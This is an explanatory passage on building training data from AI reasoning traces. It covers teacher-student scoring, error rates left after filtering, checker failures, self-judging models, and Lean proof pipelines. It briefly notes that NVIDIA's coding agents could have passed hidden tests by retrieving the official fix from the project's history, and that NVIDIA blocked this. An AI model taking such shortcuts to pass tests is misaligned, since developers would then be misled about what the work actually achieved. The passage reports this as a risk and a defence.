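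If the student gives "38" a probability of 20% after "3 × 12 =" and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is −3.0, and training makes that token less probable. If the teacher also gives it 20%, the score is zero. The student gets feedback on every step without anyone labelling steps, but the score reflects what the teacher would write, which may be wrong. Some of NVIDIA's teachers started from a version of the student, which makes subliminal learning more likely.

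### Errors that remain after filtering

Few developers publish counts of the errors left in their traces. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), on training open models for the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, is an exception. After an outcome check, a language-model agent read 1,144 traces in full and removed 16, or 1.4%. Seven contained contradictions, five went off task, three were indecisive and one contained an unjustified rule.

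That rate is low, perhaps because a whole grid of coloured cells is hard to get right by luck. It also includes only the cases that one model detected, so the true rate could be higher.

A medical audit is much less reassuring, although it examined a student's output rather than its training data. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a model before and after training on another model's reasoning. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, 22.1% of the original model's steps were wrong, compared with 37.5% of the trained model's, excluding steps that the audit couldn't classify. The trained model wrote fewer steps per answer but made more errors, about 2.3 per answer compared with 1.8. A filter that checks only final answers would keep all of these traces as training data for another student.

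The outcome check can also fail. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that rules may reject an equivalent answer, such as "two dozen" instead of "24", while superficial cues can sway a model judge. It recommends that developers publish the checker version, the filtering rule and the known failures with the data. Without these details, readers can learn little about a dataset's contents from the label "verified".

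### With and without an exact check

In these reports, when a program can easily compare an answer with the correct one or run a test, developers mostly filter traces that way and don't check the individual steps. Judges are more common for chat, open-ended writing and scientific explanations, where there may be no single right answer.

For such tasks, DeepSeek-V4 grades its own responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves it as both writer and judge. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human labels and gives robust scores. But a judge that shares all its weights with the generator is likely to miss the errors that the generator makes. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses a separate reward model for chat, which compares each response with one from Google's Gemma 4 31B and averages the scores over several criteria.

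Exact checks also need protection against shortcuts. NVIDIA's coding agents could have passed the hidden tests by finding the official fix in the project's later history, so NVIDIA deleted that history and blocked attempts to download it. Its developers also note that a test result can reward a solution reached through poor work or penalize one reached through good work.

In formal mathematics, a judge can be combined with an exact check. One evaluation pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* generates solutions in ordinary language, and the model discards those that fail its own review. An agent then uses the remaining solutions to guide a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check step by step. If the judge accepts a flawed solution, the agent may waste effort on it, but the program will still reject an invalid formal proof. Rejecting a sound solution is harder to recover from, because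 the agent may lose the idea it needed.
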